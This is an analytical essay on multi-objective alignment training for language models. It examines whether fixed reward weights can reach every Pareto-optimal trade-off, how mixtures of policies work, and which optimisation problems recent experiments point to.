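In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. They consider this critical for language models because the relation between a model's parameters and its average rewards is complicated. But a complicated relation doesn't by itself make the front non-convex. The front's shape depends on which average rewards the model can achieve, regardless of how its parameters produce them.

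*Panacea* (2024) proves that the achievable set is convex if the model can represent any probability distribution over responses, because it can then imitate a random choice between any two policies. Weighted sums therefore reach the whole front, apart from the problem of ties. (The proof treats the KL penalty as if it averaged exactly. In fact the combined policy has at most the average penalty, which only helps.)

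Imitating a random choice between two models takes some care. If $P_1(s)$ and $P_2(s)$ are the probabilities that each model would have written the text so far, the combined model must choose the next token $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\alpha P_1(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)P_2(s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\alpha P_1(s) + (1-\alpha)P_2(s)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of choosing the first model. This is the replacement formula again. Here it preserves the probability of every complete response as well as the averages, since only one history leads to each state. Averaging the token probabilities with fixed weights is different, and could produce a response that starts as a refusal and ends as instructions.

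A real network can't represent every distribution. Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums with positive weights reach the whole front if the available policies include all their mixtures, but they call this an idealisation for any single network. If some mixtures are missing, a single network could in principle have a trade-off on the front that no weighted sum with positive weights reaches.

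The experiments of Lu and colleagues don't demonstrate such a trade-off. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One of their methods changes the weights during training. These are its results with a common training algorithm, averaged over the models on each front:

| Weights | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
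| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring efficiency | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

Lu and colleagues report that the new front dominates those from fixed weights. A model that dominates another also has a higher weighted sum for any positive weights, so the fixed-weight training runs had not maximised their own objective. The result is good evidence that changing the weights helps training, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a fully optimised weighted sum could achieve. They also found only limited gains for two other models, in which shorter responses consistently had lower accuracy.

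Other work points to training difficulties. Liu and colleagues studied an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither reward, the other gets the same credit whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately before adding them up doubles the credit for earning both, and it improved accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 6.3%. They also found that a model may concentrate on the easiest objective almost regardless of how the objectives are weighted.

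Lee and colleagues kept the weighted sum but trained one model on many different weights, which they wrote into the prompt. They gradually shifted training towards the weights on which it performed worst. On a test of harmlessness against helpfulness, the weighted score at the worst-performing weights was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. When they instead drew mostly balanced weights throughout training, the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness collapsed.

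*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis for simulated robots. The objectives called for conflicting updates to the network in up to 53% of training steps, and adding them together early cancelled as much as 65% of the learning signal. Processing each objective separately before weighting it, and rewarding the network for behaving differently under different weights, nearly doubled the hypervolume for a simulated humanoid. The paper attributes the gain to better optimisation and says the method doesn't overcome the geometric limits of weighted sums.

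None of these experiments identifies an undominated trade-off in a language model that weighted sums can't reach, or tests whether users with nonlinear utilities would be better off with different probabilities. Kim and colleagues prove that a small set of models can be nearly optimal for every choice of weights, but this guarantee doesn't extend to users with nonlinear utilities. In the two-response example without a penalty, either "always A" or "always B" is optimal for any choice of weights, but both are worthless to someone who wants the smaller average to be large.

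A provider could serve that user by sending each prompt to one of the two models at random. Whether this is sensible depends on who receives the responses. An even mixture of a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything balances average helpfulness and harmlessness, but it refuses half the harmless questions and answers half the dangerous ones. Each response usually matters to the person who reads it, so ESR is often the better criterion. The trainer can then apply the utility to each complete response and use the result as an ordinary reward.

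This no longer works if the utility covers several conversations with the same person. The model would then need information about how the earlier ones went, which the current transcript may not contain.
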